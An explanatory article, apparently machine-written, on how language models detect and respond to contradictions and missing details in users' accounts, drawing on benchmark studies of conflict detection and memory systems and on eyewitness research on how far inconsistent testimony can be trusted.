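# How AI models should respond to self-contradictory or incomplete accounts from users

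## Contradictions, gaps and the ways a model can respond

People ask large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about their health, money, contracts and computer code. The model relies on what the user types, which is often incomplete or inconsistent because people forget things, change their minds partway through, or do not know which details matter. The model can then ask for clarification, point out the problem, or pick an interpretation and answer. Doctors and lawyers face much the same choice with patients and clients. Most research on how AI models handle such accounts concerns missing information, called "underspecification", rather than conflicting information.

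A user might tell a chatbot that they take no regular medicines, then mention some messages later that they are taking their warfarin as usual and ask which painkiller to take. The common painkillers ibuprofen and aspirin raise the risk of serious bleeding in anyone taking warfarin, a blood thinner, so doctors usually suggest paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead. The right answer therefore depends on which statement is true and on things the user has not mentioned, such as their age and whether they have stomach ulcers, kidney disease or liver disease.

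### Gaps and contradictions

An account is everything a user has told the model about a situation, in one message or over many. The last message often leaves out part of it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, searched 670 commercial chatbot conversations, and 7,463 from a public collection called PRISM, for explicit details such as a budget, a place or a comparison. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, the final message lacked at least one kind of detail that the user had given earlier. For example, a shopper who has asked for a light laptop and set a $900 limit may end by asking only "Which is better?" The budget is still part of the account, so its absence from the last message is not a gap.

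A gap is a missing fact that would change the right answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely. It treats a problem as a set of variables, the rules that link them, and the values known so far. Let Ω be the set of all complete assignments of values that fit the rules and the known values, and let Y be the variable the user cares about. If Y has the same value in every member of Ω, the answer is settled, even if other variables are still unknown. If Y takes more than one value, the problem is underspecified. The paper's example is a guessing game in which an animal can swim, which leaves shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. Learning whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to tell all four apart, and no smaller set of facts is, so the problem is missing three facts. But if the animal is a shark, the question about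 gills is enough on its own.

Under this definition, whether the user has a stomach ulcer may well be a gap in the painkiller case, but their eye colour is not, because it doesn't affect the advice. When the user's account contradicts itself, Ω is empty, because no state of the world fits everything they have said. More facts cannot help until the user withdraws or corrects something.

Real requests seldom have such clear rules, and some gaps matter more than others. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, separate critical gaps, which make a good answer difficult, from minor ones, which do not. A request for the "best team in the league", an example from *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), is nearly impossible to answer until the model knows which league the user means. A request can also have many good answers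 without containing a gap. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that "Write a poem about AI" is a complete request with endless valid answers, whereas "Recommend me a good book" leaves out the reader's age, interests and language.

A contradiction is a pair of statements in one account that cannot both be true, or a pair of requirements that cannot both be met, such as a one-page summary that quotes a ten-page letter in full. Many accounts contain incompatible statements without a contradiction because the user has explicitly revised one of them, as in "Sorry, I forgot, I do take warfarin." *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses test dialogues built around the difference between what a user has mentioned and what remains in effect. In one, the user asks for the cost of four bags and then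 suggests buying two. The right total is $150 if the user goes on to accept that idea and $300 if they reject it. Models often get such dialogues wrong, even though neither version contains a contradiction and both mention the same two quantities.

An implicit conflict occurs when a user says something incompatible with an earlier statement that still applies, and gives no sign of meaning to replace the earlier one. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, give the example of a user who wants a trip planned for a wife and children and later requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show, without saying that the children will stay at home. The plan is possible, since the parents could hire a babysitter, but Wang and colleagues accept that such conflicts may rest on common sense. The warfarin case is a clearer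 conflict because, on any ordinary reading, a person who takes warfarin as usual takes a regular medicine.

Wang and colleagues also count it as an explicit revision when a user names a new value that is incompatible with the old one, even without a word like "actually" or "instead". This works for requests, such as when a user who asked for a hotel in Rome now asks for one in Milan. But whether someone takes warfarin does not depend on what they typed last, so a model should not automatically prefer the later of two conflicting factual statements. In practice, models mostly follow the latest message when a conflict is implicit.

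### Ambiguous words and false beliefs

An ambiguous word is neither a gap nor a contradiction. A user who writes that they had "a drink" with their tablet has mentioned the drink, but it could be water or whisky. Huang and colleagues set ambiguity aside, and *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (Chang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats vague wording, inconsistent instructions and misinformation under separate headings. The difference matters in practice, because an ambiguous word at least leaves something in the text for a model to ask about. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on tasks whose goal, context or constraint is missing or ambiguous. Agents finished a larger share of tasks when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous, by 5.2 percentage points, but every finished run with a missing constraint failed the check for that constraint.

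A user's account can be complete and consistent but rest on a false belief about the world. For example, a user might think ibuprofen must be safe with warfarin because shops sell it without a prescription. As Chang and colleagues note, an error of this kind carries no obvious contradiction, so the model has to compare the user's words with its own knowledge. It can then correct the user outright. It cannot do so when a user writes both "I take no regular medicines" and "my warfarin", because it cannot tell from general medical knowledge what this person takes.

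### The possible responses

Herlihy and colleagues sorted chatbot replies to incomplete requests into five types: refusing, answering directly, hedging with several conditional answers, clarifying with up to three questions, and interrogating with more than three. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that write long research reports, uses a shorter list in which the agent asks, answers on a stated assumption, or shows no sign of having recognised the omission. Both lists concern gaps. When an account contradicts itself, the model can also tell the user about the conflict. A model with access to files or a search engine can also look for the fact.

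| Response | What the model does | In the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Puts a clarifying question, whose answer would settle the gap or contradiction | Asks whether the user is taking warfarin at the moment |
| Flag | Tells the user that two statements conflict, with or without a question | Points out that the user reported no regular medicines and then mentioned warfarin |
| State an assumption | Adopts one interpretation and names it in the answer | Suggests paracetamol, "assuming you do take warfarin" |
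| Answer for each possibility | Gives conditional answers | Gives one recommendation for a person on warfarin and another for a person who is not |
| Look the fact up | Consults a file, record or search engine | Reads the medication list in a linked health record |
| Decline | Gives no answer, perhaps with a referral | Tells the user to ask a pharmacist |
| Resolve silently | Picks a side or fills the gap without telling the user | Recommends ibuprofen, as for a person on no medicines |

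Silent resolution is sometimes reasonable, because most requests leave something out and a reply that listed every small assumption would be unreadable. But the user cannot tell from the reply whether the model weighed the conflict and chose a side or never noticed it. Wen and colleagues checked both the agents' reasoning and their final answers for signs that they had noticed the problem, whereas a user may see only the answer. A model that makes the safer choice and recommends paracetamol without explaining why still leaves the user unaware that the ibuprofen in the cupboard is dangerous.

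Answering for each possibility avoids both guessing and delay, but it gives the user more to read. Herlihy and colleagues use the example of a user who asks whether an outfit suits tonight's event. If the reply covers every kind of event, the user has to find the part that applies. The number of cases also grows quickly, with three open yes-or-no facts making eight combinations. Asking questions takes effort from the user too. A model over-asks when the account was already clear or when the answer would change nothing.

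Search can't find facts that only the user knows, and Wen and colleagues argue that agents should distinguish what further search can settle from what only the user can supply. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of search on 653 questions with pictures that people had posted on Korean websites, and on a second version of each question that spelled out the missing details. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the originals. Web search raised this by 7.6 points, but the model scored 57.6% on the spelled-out questions without any search. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of adding the missing details, because the rewriting also put into words what the picture showed. Searching can also use a lot of computation. In *AM-Bench*, agents with missing or ambiguous context used on average 66,600 more tokens (the word fragments in which models read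 and write) than agents with full instructions, and succeeded no more often. One plausible reason for the extra tokens is that the agents were hunting for the right data source.

A model can combine these responses in one short reply. It can assume the user takes warfarin, recommend paracetamol and warn against ibuprofen and aspirin, mention that the user earlier reported no regular medicines, and ask about their age and other conditions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar combination in a health chatbot built by a Google team. The chatbot shows its current best answer in one column and its clarifying questions in another, so the user has something to read while deciding whether to reply.

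### How often requests leave out needed facts

Estimates of how many requests have gaps run from about a quarter to more than three quarters, and much of the difference comes from how each study defines a gap. Herlihy and colleagues had a language model label 600 random English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and more than 23% had a critical gap. Kirsten and colleagues did the same with 500 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and their labelling model marked more than 75% as underspecified. They used a looser definition, counting any question that lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. They also kept only questions of 15 to 100 characters, which leave little room for background. The 23% figure is probably closer to the share of requests with a gap that matters.

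Either way, the labelling model had to guess what the user had in mind. Experimenters who give people the full facts beforehand can see what gets left out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and assigned most of them a chatbot to consult. The team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message held only part of the information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which hired annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window. They conveyed all of it 34% of the time. Thirty conversations is a small sample, and people describing their own symptoms might do better or worse than people given a scenario.

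The omissions have consequences, but these are hard to separate from the effects of other problems. When given the whole scenario, the models in the UK study named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. Missing information explains only part of that drop, because the models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of the conversations, and many participants did not then name it themselves.

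To study what people leave out, Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 203 research questions that three junior researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 pairs, the last version contained information absent from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The sample included only questions that someone had already seen a reason to reword, so these figures show kinds of omission but give little indication of how common omission is. None of these studies counted contradictions.

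### How a chat model's position differs from a doctor's

A doctor who hears about the warfarin can check the patient's record, which probably lists the prescription, and order a blood test to see whether the drug is having an effect. Sayres and colleagues add that clinicians are trained and examined in history-taking, and that people talking face to face can read nonverbal cues. A lawyer can ask to see the contract. A chat model has only the text by default. It cannot examine anyone, and it can read a record only if someone has connected it to one. It also depends on the user to volunteer the right information, and *"What's Up, Doc?"* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) observes that patients do not always know what is important.

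The model may also have only one reply in which to help. Paruchuri and colleagues collected 11,000 real conversations in which people sought health information from chatbots, and 55% of them consisted of a single user message and its reply. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which covered chatbot use more broadly, found that users wrote at least one follow-up in 61.5% of conversations, so more than a third ended after one reply. These shares partly reflect how chatbots behave, since users have little reason to write back to a model that rarely asks questions. Still, if a model replies only with a question, the user may leave without an answer, which seldom happens when a doctor questions a patient in person.

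## Noticing that an account conflicts or leaves something out

A model can only ask about a contradiction or gap that it has noticed. In recent tests, models missed most contradictions that the user had not signalled, even when the testers asked them to look. Wang and colleagues set out steps for finding contradictions in requirements, such as a parent's wishes for a family trip. The same steps work for facts, with one more to catch gaps.

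### A procedure for checking an account

1. Extract each claim and requirement, along with the words that support it.
2. Attach a time and a scope to each one, meaning the period it covers and the person, task or thing it concerns.
3. Drop whatever the user has openly replaced, and any requirement that belonged to a task now finished.
4. Add what the remaining statements imply.
5. Compare the statements in pairs and mark any two that cannot both hold.
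6. List the facts that the answer depends on and mark those that the account does not supply.

In the warfarin case, the first step identifies two claims and a request. The user says they take no regular medicines, says they are taking their warfarin as usual, and wants a painkiller. The model then needs to work out when each claim applies and to whom. Both claims could be true if the user had written that they took warfarin until March, or if the warfarin belonged to their mother. But "as usual" indicates that the user takes it now, and "my warfarin" indicates that it is theirs, so the two claims conflict.

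The third step removes nothing, because the user never wrote anything like "Sorry, I forgot". The two claims still do not openly conflict, because one is about medicines in general and the other names a single drug. They conflict only once the model infers that someone who takes warfarin as usual takes a regular medicine. Wang and colleagues call this kind of conflict implicit, meaning that at least one of the two incompatible requirements is implied rather than stated.

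Which absent facts matter depends on how the contradiction is resolved. If the user takes warfarin, ibuprofen is a poor choice with or without an ulcer. If they do not, ibuprofen becomes an option, but an ulcer or kidney disease would be a reason to avoid it. Liver disease matters either way, because it affects how much paracetamol is safe. A practical test for each absent fact is to imagine two plausible values for it and see whether the advice changes. This test roughly follows Huang and colleagues' definition of a gap.

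Long accounts take more work to check because the number of pairs of claims grows faster than the number of claims. Twenty claims form 190 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. The model can skip pairs on unrelated subjects, since a claim about the user's medicines can seldom conflict with one about their holiday. Some contradictions also involve more than two statements. If a user writes that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cat, and Cat is older than Ann, any two of the statements are compatible, but all three cannot be true. To notice this, the model has to combine two of them, for example to infer that Ann is older than Cat, and compare the result with the third. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) represents such claims as arrows between points, so that a contradiction forms a loop. A program can find a loop quickly, but finding the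 smallest set of arrows whose removal would break every loop is much harder, and even that set would not show which statement was false.

### How often models notice in short conversations

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, UC-Bench, to test whether models detect when a user's new message conflicts with earlier ones. It contains 300 dialogues. The final user message is labeled as consistent with what came before in 87 of them, as an explicit revision in 86, and as an implicit conflict in 127. The dialogues come in equal numbers from WildChat, LMSYS and ShareGPT, three public collections of chatbot conversations. About two thirds are in English and the rest in Chinese, and they average three turns.

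The histories are real, but annotators wrote most of the conflicts. The team first searched 152 WildChat dialogues that a language model had rated as highly suitable, but found no implicit conflict they could identify reliably. Two annotators therefore wrote new final messages, and three reviewers checked them. The failed search suggests that clear implicit conflicts are uncommon in such tasks, which included writing, coding and planning. It is weak evidence about medical or legal accounts, because the team had excluded one-off factual questions. UC-Bench thus mainly tests conflicting requirements and does not cover cases like the warfarin one, where the facts conflict.

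In one test, 16 models replied to 60 dialogues that ended in an implicit conflict, and an LLM judge decided whether each reply recognised the conflict. On average the models did so in 19.79% of cases, and the best two reached 31.67%. A model that detected the conflict but resolved it silently would fail this test, so the researchers also asked the models to give each dialogue one of the three labels. The models then identified an average of 25.00% of the same 60 conflicts.

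| Model | Recognised in the reply (60 conflicts) | Labelled correctly when asked (same 60) | Labelled correctly when asked (all 127) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.67% | 53.33% | 55.12% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 31.67% | 41.67% | 39.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.00% | 11.67% | 11.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.33% | 40.00% | 43.31% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini | 6.67% | 5.00% | 4.72% |
| Average of all 16 | 19.79% | 25.00% | 26.82% |

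Asking outright about conflicts raised scores for 11 of the 16 models, mostly by modest amounts, and lowered them for five. This suggests that most of the low scores were not caused by models resolving conflicts without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 recognised 30% of the conflicts in its replies but labelled only about 12% as conflicts when asked. It may have detected the tension but classed both requirements as achievable, for example if parents hired a babysitter. Scores on the two tests were correlated across the models (0.72), but one explained only about half of the variation in the other.

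The models' most common mistake was labeling an implicit conflict as normal dialogue. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the models' reasoning with the annotators' written reason for each conflict. In most errors, the model's reasoning had left out the annotators' reason. This makes sense, because an implicit conflict lies between things the user never wrote. In the family trip, the user asks for quiet places that the children will enjoy, then for a late-night jazz show. To see the conflict, a model must infer that the whole plan should suit children and that the new activities are for adults. If it misses either one, the message looks like an ordinary addition to the plan.

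A model that finds the reason for a conflict may still choose the wrong label. In the family trip example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B noted that the new activities might not suit children. It then took "also add" to mean that the user was extending the plan, reasoned that suitable arrangements were possible, and chose the normal label. Many people might choose the same label, but the paper gives no score for people who labelled UC-Bench without knowing the intended answer. The reviewers who approved the conflicts were checking labels that annotators had already chosen.

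Some evidence suggests that the labels are not arbitrary. Two reviewers who independently labelled 100 dialogues from a related training set matched the intended labels 93% and 95% of the time, and Qwen3.5-4B caught 84% of UC-Bench's implicit conflicts after training on that set. Models therefore probably score low partly because they overlook real conflicts and partly because they apply a looser standard of compatibility.

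### Long conversations and stored memories

UC-Bench dialogues take only a few minutes to read. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on much longer ones. Its benchmark, BEAM, consists of 100 synthetic conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, with 2,000 questions that test ten memory abilities. One is contradiction resolution, in which the model has to detect and reconcile incompatible statements that the user made far apart in the conversation. An LLM judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point that a good answer should contain.

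In 2025, four models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored between 0 and 0.053 on contradiction resolution, which the researchers called the weakest of the ten abilities. Those models are now old, and newer systems have done far better. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each full 100,000-token conversation, with its extra reasoning turned off. It scored 25.63%, still the lowest of its ten results. The same model scored 51.56% with E-mem, a memory system that rebuilds the relevant episodes before answering.

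Memory systems are programs that store material from past conversations and retrieve some of it when the user writes again. Several have reported higher BEAM scores:

- *MemStrata* (2026) reports 0.788 on million-token conversations, against 0.742 for a simpler retrieval method. With only 30 questions, that difference amounts to little more than one answer.
- *Context as an Environment* (2026) reports 88.1 out of 100 on the 10-million-token conversations for a system called Scroll, which uses the model Qwen3.8-Max with reasoning on. Published scores for three other systems range from 32.5 to 58.8.
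- *Eywa* (2026) reports a mean of 93.21% on 70 contradiction questions, with full marks on 52.

These studies used different models, judges and conversation lengths, so their figures cannot be ranked against each other. They do show that the task is now feasible and that results depend heavily on how a system stores what the user wrote. According to *Context as an Environment*, a system needs both values of a disputed fact, in order and with their sources, but many stores supply only the current one. If a store replaces "takes no regular medicines" with "takes warfarin", a model that reads it later cannot detect the contradiction. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) compared two versions of one memory system. The version that sorted memories into types answered 29 of 70 contradiction questions correctly, compared with 19 for the version without types and 5 for Mem0, another memory system.

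Storage cannot be the only obstacle, though, because GPT-6 Luna did poorly even with the entire conversation in its context. BEAM is also easier than ordinary use in one respect, because its questions are about the disputed fact itself, which directs the model to the right statements. A user's request for a painkiller doesn't direct the model to them.

BEAM also tests for gaps, using questions that the conversation does not contain enough information to answer. The model should say that it does not know. GPT-6 Luna scored 32.50% on these, its second-lowest result, and the seven memory systems that Fu and colleagues tested with it scored between 17.50% and 42.50%. Noticing that a user never mentioned an ulcer is probably harder, because no question points to the missing information and the model must first work out that ulcers matter.

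### Changes, contradictions and conditions

Statements that look incompatible may need different treatment. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, distinguish three kinds of conflict:

- A dynamic conflict arises when the user's situation really changes, for example when they move to another city. The later statement is then the valid one.
- A static conflict arises when a later statement contradicts a fact that cannot change, such as a birthplace.
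- A conditional conflict arises when both statements are true in different circumstances, as when someone drinks coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

Only the static kind is strictly a contradiction. The statements about cities and drinks are compatible once the model attaches a date to each city and a time of day to each drink, which is the purpose of the second step in the procedure.

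Tao and colleagues tested six memory systems on simulated histories of 12 users, each with about 52 sessions and 204,000 tokens. On average, the systems answered 59% of questions correctly for conditional conflicts, 36% for dynamic conflicts and 29% for static conflicts, in which the history contains incompatible statements about a fixed fact. A-Mem was the best at recognising static conflicts, but did so only about 25% of the time. Memobase gave the expected answer to 42% of the static questions but recognised the contradiction in only 7% of cases, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a system has noticed the contradiction.

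The 29% figure warrants some caution. Tao and colleagues count the earlier statement as true and the later one as false, but a user who gives two birthplaces could have made the mistake either time. A system that answers with the later birthplace is marked wrong, even though the conversation may not show which one is correct. The recognition score avoids this problem because it requires only that the system detect the conflict.

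An account can also conflict with other records. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, simulated 480 people whose profiles, plans, self-reports, activity logs and device logs conflicted on matters such as exercise and sleep. Models had to answer questions about what each person had really done, or skip those where the evidence was too weak. The most accurate language model answered 70.0% correctly. A statistical method that had learned from examples how each source tends to err reached 80.3%. The language models rarely skipped questions. GPT-5.4 skipped roughly 5% to 8%, and DeepSeek V3.2 skipped none.

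### What makes a conflict hard to see

Conflicting statements are harder to handle when they are far apart. In *MemConflict*, all six systems did worse when 20 to 25 sessions separated the statements than when 5 to 10 did. Adding unrelated conversation also lowered every system's scores, as did adding similar facts about other people in the user's life. In most wrong answers, the relevant statement was not among the three memories the system had retrieved. Longer text also lowered GPT-4o's scores when it read the whole text. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) reprints these scores from MemoryAgentBench, a 2025 test in which the later of two conflicting facts counts as correct. On questions about a single fact, GPT-4o's score fell from 92% to 60% as the text grew from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens.

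UC-Bench is difficult because models have to work out what the user implies. Its dialogues average three turns, so the distance between conflicting statements can't fully explain the failures. Similarly, GPT-4o scored only 28% on the shortest texts in MemoryAgentBench when a question required it to combine several facts. Models do far better on ConInstruct, which states both conflicting requirements openly in a single instruction, so they don't have to connect distant statements or infer much.

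A conflict is also easy to miss when it involves two different kinds of requirement. "Keep it under 100 words" and "write at least 300 words" both concern length, so a model that compares requirements of the same kind will catch the conflict. In a harder example from Wang and colleagues, a user wants a text in plain language for ordinary parents, and later asks for quantitative indicators and research hypotheses. The first requirement concerns the audience and the second concerns content, so the model will notice the conflict only if it recognizes that such content suits expert reviewers better than parents. Wang and colleagues do not report separate scores for conflicts of this kind, so it is unclear how much harder they are to catch.

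The warfarin case combines at least two of these difficulties. The two statements are several messages apart, and one is a general claim about medicines while the other mentions a drug in passing.

### What reasoning adds

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are much better at spotting contradictions that follow from strict rules. Lin and colleagues gave models a list of positions on a fictional map, each place described relative to the next, that could not all be true. The prompt asked for the relation between two places and allowed the answer "inconsistent". GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, spotted the contradiction in 15.00% of 380 trials, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini spotted it in 91.32% and 98.95%. The rate was 38.16% for DeepSeek-V3 and 58.42% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it.

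The same paper suggests that a model misses the contradiction when it cannot follow the chain from one place to the next. Even when the list was consistent, GPT-4o got about 72% of the relations wrong, compared with about 6% for o1-mini and at most about 3% for o4-mini. However, the paper reports no trials in which the list was consistent and "inconsistent" was an available answer, so a model that always chose "inconsistent" would have scored 100% at detecting contradictions.

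These models date from 2024 and 2025, and strict spatial rules are a favourable case for reasoning. On BEAM, Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning generally raised a model's overall score, but they did not report the effect on contradictions separately. The UC-Bench results are less encouraging. Its models could also answer "conflict" and still missed most of the implicit ones, probably because no fixed rule determines whether a jazz show belongs on a family trip. The warfarin contradiction is more like those in the map test, since it needs only one inference and hardly anyone would dispute it. A reasoning model should catch it if it makes the comparison, but a user who asks which painkiller to take has not asked it to do so.

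## Why people give inconsistent accounts, and what the inconsistency shows

The right reply to a contradiction depends on its cause, which the model has to judge. If the user misread a question, the model should ask a clearer one. If the user has changed their mind, the newer statement applies, and if they are lying, both statements may be unreliable. Experiments on witnesses suggest that a contradiction is a good reason to doubt the disputed detail, a weak reason to doubt the rest of the account, and usually a very poor reason to suspect a lie. Many people nevertheless assume that a contradiction points to a lie or a bad memory, and then distrust everything else the person has told them.

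### Where inconsistencies come from

Patients describing their symptoms to a doctor can misunderstand the question, misremember, misjudge what they remember, or put it into words badly. They can make any of these mistakes without being dishonest, and both patient and doctor may leave thinking the conversation went well.

Misunderstandings often involve ordinary words. "Do you feel better?" can mean "Have you improved?" or "Are you back to normal?", and a patient who says their tiredness began "only recently" may mean a year or two ago. Most people answer an ambiguous question without asking what it means. A question's wording can also change the answer. The psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. The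 film showed no broken glass, but 32% of the "smashed" group reported seeing some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group. A model that asks the same question twice in different words may therefore help create a contradiction in the user's account.

People forget things, and they also search their memory only as far as a question prompts them to. Most students cannot name three white foods on the spot, but almost all can name three white dairy foods. Smokers tend to underreport when a doctor asks how many cigarettes they smoke a day, and may answer more accurately if asked how long a pack lasts.

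People misjudge their health because they measure it against what they expect. A man who puts his fatigue down to age may report no problems, then mention that his son insisted he see a doctor. In one such case the doctor missed acromegaly, a disorder caused by excess growth hormone. Mood and setting also affect what people say. Volunteers rated their own health about 15% higher in a pleasant office than in a dirty, overheated laboratory. Patients may also hear a question such as "How long ago did your chest pain start?" as a reproach for waiting too long.

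The user in the warfarin case may have thought "regular medicines" meant tablets for a current illness, or forgotten the warfarin until the subject of painkillers reminded them of it. Or they may have taken it for so long that they no longer think of it as a medicine.

A user may also have changed their mind without realising it. Students who gave their views on legalising marijuana in 1973 and again in 1982 remembered their earlier views as closer to their current ones than they were. Someone who has forgotten their earlier preference will not signal the change with words like "actually" or "instead". This matters most when a model stores memories for months, since few people forget a preference within one conversation.

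People also confuse similar events. Rubínová and colleagues (2022) reanalysed five studies of memory for repeated events (abstract in the National Children's Advocacy Center's 2025 bibliography, *Inconsistencies in Children's Accounts*). Participants often attached details to the wrong occasion and changed parts of their reports when asked again. They remembered the first and last occasions better than those in between. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* describes a 75-year-old woman who compressed separate episodes from several years into a few months. A user who manages medicines for two parents or has signed two leases could mix up details in a similar way.

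People may hold back embarrassing facts at first, so a later statement can be truer than an earlier one. According to *Refugee blues*, asylum seekers with a history of sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information in official interviews and scored higher on a measure of shame. Professionals interviewed for *The texture of narrative dilemmas* described asylum seekers in the UK who revealed traumatic events gradually, as trust grew. A chatbot user who first denies drinking and later mentions a nightly bottle of wine may also be opening up gradually.

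Finally, some users lie. One might deny having a stomach ulcer so that the model will approve a drug they want to take.

### How accurate each kind of detail is

Researchers who study testimony interview a witness twice and compare the accounts detail by detail. Some details appear in both accounts, and some only in the first. Others appear only in the second, which psychologists call reminiscence. A contradictory detail changes between accounts, as when a thief's hair is blond in one and brown in the other. Researchers who staged or filmed the event can check each detail against what happened.

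Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of a wallet being stolen and had them write one statement that day and another a week later. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, showed 80 people a film of a man stalking a woman and interviewed them twice, at various points over the next nine days. Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, used simpler material to make scoring more objective. In the first experiment, 77 students tried to recall 60 pictures, and in the second, 150 students tried to recall 40 objects on a table. The tests were only minutes apart.

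| Kind of detail | Krix and colleagues | Odinot and colleagues | Stanley and Benjamin, pictures | Stanley and Benjamin, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 92% correct | 88% | 91% | 87% |
| Dropped | 86% | about 70% | 73% | 63% |
| Newly recalled | 86% | about 70% | 72% | 69% |
| Contradictory | 40% | very rare | not measured | not measured |

Repeated details were the most accurate in every experiment, but most dropped and newly recalled details were also correct. *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell, 2009) attributes new details to a change in cues. Something in the second interview may prompt a detail that the witness could not retrieve in the first. Stanley and Benjamin add that changing cues can also explain dropped details. They found no significant difference in accuracy between dropped and new details, so a detail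 is not suspect merely because the witness recalled it later.

Contradictory details were much less accurate, partly because two contradictory versions cannot both be right. A thief's hair cannot be both blond and brown, so at most half of the versions can be correct. In a 2006 experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, 49% were correct, so nearly every contradiction must have included one correct version. The 40% in the table is the accuracy of the later version alone. It is a rough figure, because contradictions made up just 3.4% of the details in the second statements, or about four per witness. Even so, it does not support preferring whatever the person said last.

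These percentages will not apply exactly to chatbot users. The witnesses were describing strangers in a short film, and most people know their own prescriptions better than that. But the researchers told the witnesses not to guess, and few people asking a chatbot for help have been told that. The ranking of the four kinds is probably a better guide than the percentages.

### Whether one contradiction discredits the rest

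Lawyers often use a single contradiction to attack a witness's whole testimony. Fisher and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because people remember the many parts of a complex event more or less independently. A witness who is wrong about the thief's hair may still remember the wallet accurately. If Fisher and colleagues are right, a listener should not be able to judge the accuracy of the rest of an account by counting its contradictions.

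The evidence only partly supports the idea that people who give inconsistent accounts are less accurate overall. Odinot and colleagues found that consistency was barely related to overall accuracy (a correlation of 0.16). But Krix and colleagues found that witnesses who contradicted themselves more often were less accurate in the rest of their statements (−0.32). Stanley and Benjamin counted dropped and newly recalled items instead of contradictions, and found that people with more of these changes were less accurate even on the items they repeated. That correlation was −0.55, but it fell to −0.25 when a few extreme participants were excluded.

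The parts of an account are therefore not fully independent, but the link is weak. The number of contradictions accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between witnesses (a correlation of −0.32). A single contradiction is even weaker evidence, because the average witness in that experiment made about four, and 86% of the details in the second statements were correct.

Stanley and Benjamin suggest that inconsistency and error are linked because people differ in how sure they need to be before they report something. Those who report half-remembered details make more mistakes, and those details are also more likely to change from one telling to the next. If so, a string of contradictions is mainly a sign that the person is guessing, and they may still be reliable about the things they are sure of.

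### How listeners react to inconsistency

Listeners tend to take inconsistency much more seriously than this evidence justifies. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, potential jurors rated a conflict with an earlier statement as the strongest sign that a witness was inaccurate. Krix and colleagues asked 81 Dutch detectives, who averaged nearly 13 years' experience of interviewing witnesses, to estimate how well the film witnesses had done. The detectives expected 29% of newly recalled details to be correct, but 86% were. They also overestimated contradictions, which made up 3.4% of the second statement. Detectives who had not yet taken lessons on interviewing witnesses put the figure at 19%, and those who had just taken them put it at 30%.

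Berman (1995), in *Effects of inconsistencies in eyewitness testimony on mock-juror decisionmaking*, tested how this distrust affects verdicts. He showed 300 people one of four versions of a videotaped robbery trial that rested mainly on one eyewitness. Her testimony was consistent in one version. In the others, the defence lawyer challenged her on four details, such as whether the robber wore a gold chain. When she was consistent, 69% of viewers voted to convict. This fell to 37% when she added details she had not mentioned before the trial, and to 20% when she contradicted herself. It made no difference whether she contradicted a pre-trial statement or something she had said earlier on the stand.

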